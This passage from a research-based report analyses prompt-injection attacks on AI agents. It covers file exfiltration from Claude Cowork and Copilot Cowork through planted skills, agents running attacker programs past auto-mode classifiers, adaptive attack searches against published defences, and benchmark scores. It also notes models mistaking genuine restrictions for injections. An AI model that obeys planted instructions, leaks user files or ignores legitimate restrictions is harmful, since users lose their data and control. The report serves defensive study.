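One measure counts single attempts, and the other gives the attacker 15. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the Gray Swan figures would correspond to single-attempt rates of about 2.1% and 0.6%, a 3.5-fold improvement. The real gain could be larger if some scenarios are easier to attack than others. For example, if an attack's chance of success in one scenario fell from 60% to 20% per attempt, the attacker would still almost certainly succeed within 15 tries, so the score would barely change.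 Astra clearly improved against attacks from outside OpenAI, but probably by less than it did against GPT-Red's.

Differences in training could plausibly also explain why Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 swapped ranks. Sonnet 5 may have been trained on more attacks like those in the browsing test. Or the red-teamers may have developed their attacks against a model more like Mythos 5 than Sonnet 5. Both explanations are guesses, and checking the first would require both models' training data, which outsiders don't have.

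Suspicion learned in training can also carry over to situations where it isn't wanted. According to 鲍, OpenAI reported that its models sometimes mistook genuine restrictions for prompt injections in tests of general behaviour. A model that takes a real access warning for an attacker's trick may ignore it, so making a model warier of planted instructions could also make it less obedient to legitimate ones.

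## What happens when a resistant model can read files and run commands?

Once an attack gets past a resistant model, the damage depends on what the agent can access. If it can read files and run commands, the attacker may be able to steal documents or take control of the computer. In 2026, researchers demonstrated such attacks on products running several Claude models, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but few show how often.

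### The Claude Cowork demonstration

In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can read, edit and create files in a folder the user chooses. Two days later, the security firm PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* how a document with hidden instructions could make the agent hand over a user's files.

Acting as an ordinary user, the researchers connected Cowork to a folder of property appraisals and loan estimates. They then uploaded a document that posed as a skill, a file that tells Claude how to do a particular job. People share skills online, so a user could easily pick up a hostile one. This one contained instructions in text that a human reader couldn't see. When the researchers asked Cowork to analyse the folder using the skill, the agent followed the hidden instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's account without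 asking the user for approval. The file included financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

Anthropic had prepared for a hijacked agent. Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. The virtual machine had access to little of the user's computer beyond the chosen folder, and could connect only to a short list of internet addresses. That list included Anthropic's service, which Cowork needs to work.

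But the same service also stores files for Anthropic's customers, and an attacker can be a customer. The hidden instructions included the key to the attacker's account, so the file went to the attacker's storage through an approved address. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the address, not which account would receive the file.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company had thought of the list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. The company now calls each approved address a "capability grant", because approving an address lets the agent use every function available there. By allowing traffic to its own service, Anthropic had also allowed uploads to any customer's account.

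### What the test of Opus 4.5 proves

PromptArmor ran its main demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller and less capable model than Opus. It also tested Opus 4.5, which it described as more resistant to injection, with a different document and task. In that test, a user developing an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide, and Opus 4.5 sent customer records to the attacker's account through the same weakness as in the Haiku demonstration.

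This shows that the attack can work on Opus 4.5 inside a real product, but not how often, because PromptArmor gave no success rate for either model. The result is compatible with both the 0.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 in the public competition and an attack that works every time. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* called Opus 4.5 "highly vulnerable", which goes further than the evidence.

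The two tests can't show how much safer Opus 4.5 was than Haiku either. For that, PromptArmor would have had to run the same document and task many times on both models.

A published demonstration can also hide many failures. Three months earlier, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had used the same weakness to attack Claude's chat product, as described in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused the planted instructions for a long time, partly because it found an account key in the text suspicious. These refusals slowed Rehberger down, but the theft worked reliably once he disguised the instructions.

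### A weakness reported in October

Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying the problem concerned the safety of the model. Embrace The Red argued that the problem was a security flaw in the product's default network settings. On October 30, Anthropic agreed that such reports were in scope and said it had closed this one by mistake.

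The weakness was still there when Cowork launched. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* reports that Anthropic warned users at launch about prompt injection and advised them to keep sensitive files out of Cowork's reach and watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to use Cowork to organise their desktops. The advice to watch for suspicious actions also didn't suit Cowork's intended users, people who don't program, because few of them could tell a harmful command from a normal one.

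After PromptArmor's report, Anthropic said it planned to update Cowork's virtual machine and how the machine interacts with the vulnerable service (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). By late May, the company had described a fix. A program inside the virtual machine now inspects traffic to Anthropic's service and lets a request through only if it carries the credential issued for that session, which blocks requests that use an attacker's key. Rehberger had suggested essentially the same restriction in October.

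The fix works even when the model follows injected instructions, so it protects Haiku users as well as Opus users. But it blocks only this route, and Rehberger had warned that other approved addresses might allow similar attacks.

PromptArmor sells a service that monitors companies' AI products for security risks, so it benefits when its findings alarm people. But its account of this flaw is well supported, because Rehberger had independently found the same weakness and Anthropic later described how the attack worked.

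### The lethal trifecta

An agent doesn't need a flaw as specific as Cowork's to be at risk. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can steal data from any agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

Access to files can add to the first two at once. A typical work folder holds the user's own documents alongside attachments, downloads and files from colleagues. The agent has to read the outside material to be useful, so it reads more text that an attacker could have written, with more private data in reach.

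Checking the tools that fetch this material doesn't make the material safe. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector can pass every security check and still deliver a project description that contains an injection.

Blocking the third part of the trifecta is hard because many ordinary actions can carry data out. Willison points out that an agent can leak information by loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen data. It can also put the data in a link for the user to click. The records may look normal after a theft because, as Anthropic notes, the log would show only a successful, authorised request.

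An agent can have all three parts without access to the user's disk. Rehberger's October attack stole a conversation from the user's chat history, which Claude could search. File access gives an attacker much more to steal.

Willison recommends never combining all three, which protects the data even if the model is easily fooled. Many of the most useful tasks need all three, though. An assistant that answers email, for example, has to read strangers' messages, look up private information and send replies. Companies that learn of such a leak usually block the route the attacker used to send the data out, as Anthropic did. But people who connect tools from several companies may create a route that no single company is responsible for blocking.

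Willison also wrote that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent with all three parts. That was a fair description of most models in June 2025, but it is less true of the newest ones, which reject most of the attacks in their developers' tests. His advice doesn't depend on how easy the attack is, because an agent with all three parts can leak data whenever the model fails, even if failures are rare.

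An injected agent can do damage beyond the data theft that the trifecta describes. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* lists running commands, sending messages in the user's name and scheduling the attack to repeat. France's computer emergency response centre, CERT-FR, advised in April 2026 against using autonomous personal assistants on work computers until the assistants were stable and proven. MacSouverain's *Ton agent IA a les clés de ta maison* (2026) stresses that this advice was a judgement on the products as they stood, not a permanent ban.

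### Copilot Cowork and five successes out of five

In May 2026, PromptArmor reported a similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, this time with a success rate. Copilot Cowork runs in Microsoft's cloud instead of on the user's computer. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) explains that it is powered largely by Claude models. It can read almost anything the user can open in Microsoft 365, including email and shared files.

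PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* again used a skill with planted instructions. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent activated the skill, collected download links for the user's files, and put the links in a Teams message addressed to the user. When the user opened the message, Teams tried to load images from the attacker's website, and those requests contained the links. Anyone with the links could download the files.

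Microsoft's documentation said that the agent asks permission before sending an email or posting in Teams, but the agent didn't ask when the recipient was the user. That exception seems reasonable, since a message to oneself shouldn't reveal anything to anyone else. The leak came from combining it with two normal features, displaying images and creating download links, so PromptArmor presented the leak as a risk in the product's design instead of a single bug. PromptArmor later found a separate route out of Copilot Cowork's sandbox, which Microsoft had closed by August 19, according to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*.

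The May attack succeeded in all five trials. PromptArmor first ran it on the automatic setting, which switches between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, then confirmed that the same injection worked with Opus 4.7 selected. PromptArmor didn't say how many of the five trials used each setting.

Five successes out of five is a small sample, but it rules out a low success rate for this injection in this set-up. If the true rate were below about 55%, five straight successes would occur less than 5% of the time. Yet Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt, and 5% to 6% when attackers had up to 100 adaptive attempts.

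Both results can be correct because the benchmark averages over many attacks and scenarios, while PromptArmor repeated one attack that it had probably refined until it worked.

Planting the instruction in a skill probably helped the attack as well. Users install skills for the agent to follow, so the model has less reason to doubt a line planted in one than an instruction in a stranger's email.

An internal test at Anthropic shows that a model may resist very little when an instruction seems to come entirely from the user. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared request into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the request told Claude to send out the employee's login credentials for a cloud service, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the injection came through the user's own message, this figure does not measure how often planted documents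 succeed.

Opus 4.7 also made the theft on Copilot Cowork worse. It searched more thoroughly than the automatic setting and exposed more files, including every document from that week's earlier sessions. Weak agents in the older web tests often obeyed an injection and then got stuck, whereas Opus 4.7's greater capability helped the attacker as it would have helped the user.

### When the agent runs the attacker's program

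An agent that can run commands may start a program supplied by the attacker. If it does, the model's resistance no longer matters, because the program can act without the model.

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, a summer 2026 study, demonstrated this on coding agents. The researchers took a public software library and added a malicious program, which the project's documentation presented as a security checker. They then asked the agents to test the library's security. The agents ran the supposed checker, which let the researchers execute their own code on the machine.

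The agents were Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both in modes where an automated reviewer approves commands it considers safe. The researchers built the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The researchers say they repeated it successfully "numerous times" but give no success rate, so their results don't show which of these models is more resistant.

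In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files didn't belong to the original library. Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program didn't match the source code it was supposedly built from. Both models ran the program anyway. So a model can spot evidence of an attack and still fail to act on it.

Sonnet 5 had resisted almost every attack in Anthropic's July coding test. The attack on the library may have worked because it fitted the task closely, as the most effective planted reviews in StakeBench did. Someone who asks for a security test may well want the agent to run the project's own security checker.

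The institute uses the result to argue against deploying AI agents quickly for cyber defence, so it has a position to promote. The researchers didn't try to break out of a sandbox, and isolating the agent well might have limited the damage to a disposable machine. They doubt that isolation is enough, because sandboxes have had flaws too.

In August, Rehberger reported successfully attacking Opus 5 in Claude Code. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the attack began with a request to summarise a web page, which led the agent to download a set of files. Opus 5 refused to run a program among them and wrote its own instead. Rehberger had anticipated this sensible choice, and the new program loaded another of the downloaded files, which contained the attacker's code.

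Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each, and each version succeeded three or four times. Five trials per version give only a rough estimate. Rehberger described the results as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Like the Copilot Cowork trials, these trials measure how often one carefully built attack works, not how often Opus 5 follows injections in ordinary use.

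The attack also got past auto mode, the Claude Code setting that lets the agent run commands without asking the user each time. In this mode, a classifier is supposed to stop dangerous commands. Willison (2026) notes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs, auto mode even prevented the agent from stopping the harmful code.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Anthropic had sounded more confident in public. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans in mid-August, which means many people now depend on it, whether or not the company guarantees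 it.

Asking the user to approve every command works only if the user checks each request carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often users approve an attack, but it suggests that many would approve one that looked routine.

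All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers, but criminals have started to try similar methods. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that live malware on a customer's computer had placed an instruction file in the Downloads folder, where a coding agent might read and obey it. Forever Security sells protection against such attacks, and a single case doesn't show how common they are.

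## Do the gains hold against attackers who adapt?

Much of the gain can disappear when attackers adapt. A model or filter that stops nearly every known attack may still fail against someone who studies it and keeps revising the attack. But newer models make adapting an attack harder, and casual attackers now mostly fail. In a public challenge in 2026, about 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 all failed.

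### Why known attacks are a weak test

Developers usually build a defence by training a model or tuning a filter on examples of attacks, then test it on similar ones. A good score shows that the defence handles that kind of attack, but a real attacker can choose another kind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) contrast security with ordinary machine learning, where a system that has learned only the familiar cases is still partly useful. An attacker looks for an unfamiliar case and can then use it repeatedly.

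In an adaptive evaluation, the tester proposes an attack, observes what the agent does, revises the attack and tries again. In the automated search that Nasr and colleagues built, a language model wrote eight candidate injections at a time. The software ran each one on the agent, and a second model scored from 1 to 10 how close each had come to the goal. The first model then read a selection of earlier attempts with their scores and wrote new injections, for up to 800 tries per scenario. The scores matter because a plain success or failure wouldn't show which failures had come close.

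*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive" in this research. Machine-learning researchers often use the word for an attacker who knows how the defence works, while security researchers use it for one who learns from repeated tries, and a strong attacker does both.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran in January 2025. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was then among the most resistant on AgentDojo. US staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments,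 so they didn't depend on the details of the office tasks.

CAISI also measured the effect of repeating attacks. Across five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. The average rose to 80% when the staff tried each attack 25 times, though some goals stayed hard. The model and these rates are long out of date, but the jump from 11% to 81% came entirely from changing the attacks.

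### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied this approach to 12 published defences, which fall into four groups:

- **Prompting** changes the text around the outside material. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the material. RPO adds a specially optimised instruction.
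- **Training** teaches the model to resist. The examples were Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.
- **Filters** try to detect attacks before they do harm. The four tested were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Hidden checks** rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat and looks for text that distracts it. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request, to see whether it still takes the same actions.

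RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, so results on them provide little evidence about indirect injection. The researchers looked for attacks in four ways: calculating from the model's internals which words to change, training an attacking model by reward, running the search described above, and using human competitors.

The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but most of the new rates were above 90%. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which the search raised to 96%. The trained attacker succeeded against StruQ in every case.

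The table shows the AgentDojo results for two of the models. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
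| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of resistance that didn't hold. Without any added defence, it resisted the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive search found attacks that hijacked it in three-quarters of the scenarios.

Part of the difference comes from the number of tries, because the search could make up to 800 and a scenario counted as broken if any of them worked. Repeating a fixed attack would probably have raised its success rate too. But the search seldom needed close to 800 tries. In the scenarios it broke, the median was 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for GPT-5 Mini.

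Training helped somewhat. Attackers needed a median of 14 tries to hijack the original Llama 3.3 and 37 to hijack Meta-SecAlign, the version trained against injection. The training did little to stop a persistent attacker, but the extra attempts matter if someone is watching for repeated attacks.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences offered no improvement over an undefended model, but their figures for GPT-5 Mini suggest an exception. With Spotlighting, the attack search succeeded in 47% of scenarios instead of 75%, or about 22 fewer of the 80 scenarios, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks. They note that the search's results vary a lot between runs, so the benefit might be smaller than it looks. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the agent then completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

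Knowing the defence helped the attacker too. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON. When the researchers gave it a full description of the defence, it produced instructions that took effect in the real run but not in the second one, and its success rate rose to 95%.

The team left out one family of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside material. Planted text can't change a fixed plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

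### What human attackers added

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded, and they eventually beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the automated search attacked, the competitors together succeeded in all 29 and the search succeeded in 69%.

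The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario while the automated search got a single run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A large crowd finds attacks that one automated run misses, but the contest doesn't show that a typical expert is better than the search.

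Most human submissions failed. In the Prompt Sandwiching challenge, 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded. In the same challenge, the MELON defence reduced the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode from 11.1% to 0.4%.

### Does this apply to current models?

The gains hold only partly against attackers who adapt. The search results cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 and Meta-SecAlign, all from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since changed how they train models. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign were trained on attacks prepared in advance, but Nasr and colleagues argue that robust training needs attacks that improve as the model does. In research on image recognition, only that kind of training gave meaningful protection. OpenAI and Google now train models against automated attackers, which is closer to what the researchers recommend.

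The warning about testing has held up better than the percentages. Claude Opus 5 did well in coding scenarios against Gray Swan's original automated attacker, but a stronger version succeeded in 91% of attempts on the same scenarios. Claude Fable 5.1 may be an exception, since no attack succeeded in the requests it answered itself.

### Attacks that beat strong models

Attackers can reuse some of their successful attacks when they target a new model. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5.

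The Qwen3 VL attacks also worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models. The organisers suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, whereas simpler attacks also work on weaker models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise reports that attacks carry over from more robust models to less robust ones, but not the other way.

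Competitors could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, so the collection probably favours attacks that work on several models, which may explain some of the carry-over. Only 44 attacks had succeeded against Opus 4.5, so the rates for that group are less certain. Many attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on the same model they had originally worked on, so a single failure doesn't prove that a model is immune to the attack.

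These results create a problem for any benchmark that collects successful attacks, because most of the attacks come from weak models, which are easier to beat. In this collection, 344 attacks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 315 from Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, while only 44, less than 2% of the total, came from Opus 4.5.

Attacks from the full benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 2.5% of the time, or about 67 times. At least 22 of those successes, roughly a third, came from the 44 attacks that had originally beaten it, since these worked again on at least half of the reruns. On a benchmark of only those 44 attacks, the success rate would therefore be 50% or more. That figure overstates the model's vulnerability because the attacks were chosen for having worked on it, while the 2.5% figure understates it because most of the attacks came from models that are much easier to fool. Testing a strong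 new model requires new attacks written against it, or at least against models of similar strength.

A collection of attacks can also be less varied than its size suggests. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks with nearly identical text, all written by one competitor, who told the agent that it was inside a simulation. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

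### More training examples, but the same few tricks

This kind of repetition may also weaken training. A larger collection of training attacks doesn't always produce a more resistant model, He and colleagues found.

The researchers used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train a model to write injections. They ran both against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each tool's working attacks and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen, two of them adaptive. They repeated the experiment with a Llama model and with a second training method, in which the model imitates correct behaviour instead of learning from rewards. The table gives the success rate of the most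 successful of the three attacks.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama 8B, reward | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |

The larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but this is limited evidence because each rate comes from only 40 tasks. The difference is eight tasks in the first row and one or two in the others. Even an eight-task difference would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The two Llama collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so the Llama rows hardly test whether more examples help.

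*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the untrained Qwen model, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. The experiment also compares training on one collection with training on the other, rather than with no training, so it doesn't show that training on attacks makes a model easier to hijack than it was before.

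He and colleagues blame repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by reusing the trick than by looking for another. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. When the researchers sorted the attacks by technique, they found both collections soon stopped adding new techniques. This makes the explanation plausible, though the two collections may differ in other ways that affect training.

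Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking model for finding a technique that isn't yet in the collection. Adaptive attackers hijacked agents trained with it in 0% to 10% of the same 40 tasks, after around 250 tries at each. The trained Qwen model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original. The hijacking rate is far lower than Meta-SecAlign's 96%, but the attackers weren't equally strong. A model with about four billion parameters wrote the adaptive attacks, at least in the comparison of the two collections, whereas Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

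### Six thousand attempts without a leak

One test outside the laboratory went much better for the defender. In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an email address and invited the public to try to make it reveal the secrets in a file. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, agent software that anyone can install, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. It had about fifteen lines of instructions never to reveal the secrets, run commands or change its own files in response to an email.

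In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in the first three days. They included fake support tickets, supposed emergencies and messages in several languages. By June, there had been about 6,000 attempts, and nobody had obtained the secret.

By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 6,000 independent attempts would put the true success rate below about 0.05%. These attempts weren't independent, since one person sent 20 variations in four minutes, but the result is still good evidence that a single email from an ordinary attacker is unlikely to hijack this model.

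The hackmyclaw challenge is much weaker evidence about attackers who adapt. According to its page (hackmyclaw, 2026), the assistant read its mail every three hours and didn't answer failed attempts. Competitors learned only that an attempt had failed, not how close it had come, so they couldn't use the feedback that makes adaptive attacks effective. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker exchanging 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than one sending 20 variations at once.

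The number of attacks also made each one easier to recognise. Around the 500th email, the assistant wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise, and it began skipping messages that looked like injections. Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. In a normal inbox, a single hostile email would arrive among genuine ones. The attackers' goal was also unusually obvious, because the instructions named the file they wanted.

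Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, takes the failure of 6,000 attempts as a sign that developers' training has made injection much harder, which matches Willison's own experience. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

Such an attacker wouldn't have needed replies from the assistant. Irarrázaval published its configuration, so anyone willing to pay for the model could have built a copy, practised on it in private and sent only the email that worked. The prize was at most $1,000, which gave people little reason to go to that trouble.

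## What do outside tests on realistic office work find?

Security firms that test agents on office work usually report higher attack success rates than developers do. In PromptArmor's FrontierBreach, published in November 2026, attacks succeeded 2.4% to 10.0% of the time against the five most resistant models and at least 30% of the time against 15 of the other 17. In a May test by another firm, Alice, every model failed most of the scenarios. Both firms sell protection against such attacks.

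### Professional tasks with an attack inside

PromptArmor built its test from GDPval, a collection of tasks based on professional work. One FrontierBreach task is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. PromptArmor's software takes such tasks and adds attacks modelled on real ones its researchers have found. The attacker may want to steal data, install ransomware (which locks files until the owner pays) or change a system without permission. A program then checks whether the attack worked.

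PromptArmor ran 22 models, all at medium effort, a setting that limits how much a model reasons. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
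| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The leaderboard is labeled "k=5", for five attempts, but doesn't give the number of test cases. There were probably 210 results per model, the smallest total that can produce all 22 scores. For example, 5 successes out of 210 give Carbon's 2.4%, and 21 give Opus 5's 10.0%.

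PromptArmor's 210 results may come from 210 cases, each attempted five times but counted once, presumably as a success if any attempt worked. They may also come from 42 cases, with all five attempts at each counted separately. PromptArmor writes that attacks succeeded "in 34.9% of test cases" on average, which fits the first reading better but doesn't prove it.

If the first reading is right, an attacker has a 10.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within five attempts, and a single attempt works between 2% and 10% of the time. If the second is right, a single attempt works 10.0% of the time, and at least one attack succeeded in between 5 and 21 of the 42 cases.

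### Which differences are real

With 210 separate cases, Carbon's lead over Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 is unlikely to be due to chance. But Carbon and Argon are only four successes apart, and Astra and Opus 5 only five, so chance could explain either gap. The margins of error also overlap for all ten models that scored between 30.0% and 39.0%, including GPT-5.6 Sol, so their order means little.

The test shows clear differences between some models from the same developer. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Grok 4.7 did much better than Grok 4.5. But Kimi K3.1 Pro did clearly worse than Kimi K3, so a higher version number doesn't guarantee more resistance.

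If there were only 42 cases, the margins are too narrow, because five attempts at the same case tend to end the same way. At worst, the margin for Opus 5 would be about ±9 points, and its gap to Carbon could be due to chance. The gap between Astra and Sol would still be too large to explain by chance.

Carbon may also have had an easier test. PromptArmor reports a 34.9% average for an "original" 21 models, and the leaderboard scores give that average only when Carbon is excluded, so PromptArmor probably added Carbon later. If it chose attacks that worked well on the first 21 models, they would be less suited to Carbon.

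### One model, several scores

For Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the table combines the FrontierBreach results with the July Gray Swan figures that Schneier quotes, the browsing result in The Decoder, OpenAI's result as TechRepublic reports it, and the result for the stronger coding attack in Anthropic's September system card.

| Test | What the rate counts | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
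| Gray Swan, July | Success within 1 attempt | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan, July | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| OpenAI's indirect test | Single attempts | – | 3.77% |
| Anthropic's browsing test, no safeguards | Single attempts | 3.7% | – |
| FrontierBreach | Five attempts, counting unclear | 10.0% | 33.3% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | Single attempts | 90.93% | – |

Attackers succeeded more often against Opus 5 on FrontierBreach than on the Gray Swan benchmark, despite having fewer attempts. The success rate within five attempts can be at most five times the single-attempt rate. With five attempts, attackers would have succeeded at most about 1% of the time on the July benchmark and about 2% on the harder September version, where the single-attempt rate was 0.4%. The 10.0% rate on FrontierBreach is at least about five times as high for the same number of attempts, and the difference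 is larger if 10.0% is a single-attempt rate.

The most likely reason is that the attacks were different. Anthropic uses Gray Swan's tools to test its own models, so Claude may have had more practice against attacks like Gray Swan's. PromptArmor started from attack methods it had found itself, and criticises other benchmarks for relying on outdated ones. Claude's familiarity with Gray Swan's style of attack would also explain why Opus 5's lead over Sol was tenfold on the Gray Swan benchmark but about threefold here, though nobody outside Anthropic can check what Claude trained on.

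The tasks also differ. In a long professional task, an agent works through many documents, some of which may contain genuine instructions. Length alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks on a given model were no more likely to succeed in its longer runs. The attacker's goals seem less important, since both tests include serious harms such as data theft. However, PromptArmor's goals may be closer to the user's task than Gray Swan's, and StakeBench showed that such goals are much easier to achieve.

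The software around a model can greatly change how often attacks succeed. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tested injections that persist in an agent's memory from one session to the next, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Indirect attacks succeeded more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, by 12.50 points with GPT-5 and 17.01 with Gemini. Switching models within the same system changed the success rate by only 1.39 points in OpenClaw and 3.12 in Claude Code. Both models are old and were easy to hijack in this test, so the small difference between them doesn't mean that the choice of model never matters.

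Scoring can have an even larger effect. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the recorded runs of one benchmark in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when an attack counted as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, but 1.2% when the scoring also checked what the agent had done with the tool. In one email test, the first method could count any sent message as a success, while the second would count only a message that sent the stolen file to the attacker. The paper also found a fault that would make any model look resistant, because it removed 91% of the attacks before the agent saw them but still counted each one as a trial.

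A model's rate depends on the attacks, tasks, software and scoring used, so neither 2.0% nor 10.0% is Opus 5's true rate. To estimate how often Opus 5 would fail in a particular office, testers would need a representative sample of the hostile messages that reach that office, but both benchmarks use attacks selected or designed to be effective. Products can also add protection. According to The Decoder, Claude Cowork scans incoming material for hidden instructions before the model reads it and separately blocks dangerous actions.

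### Why ENT-IPI Bench reports such high rates

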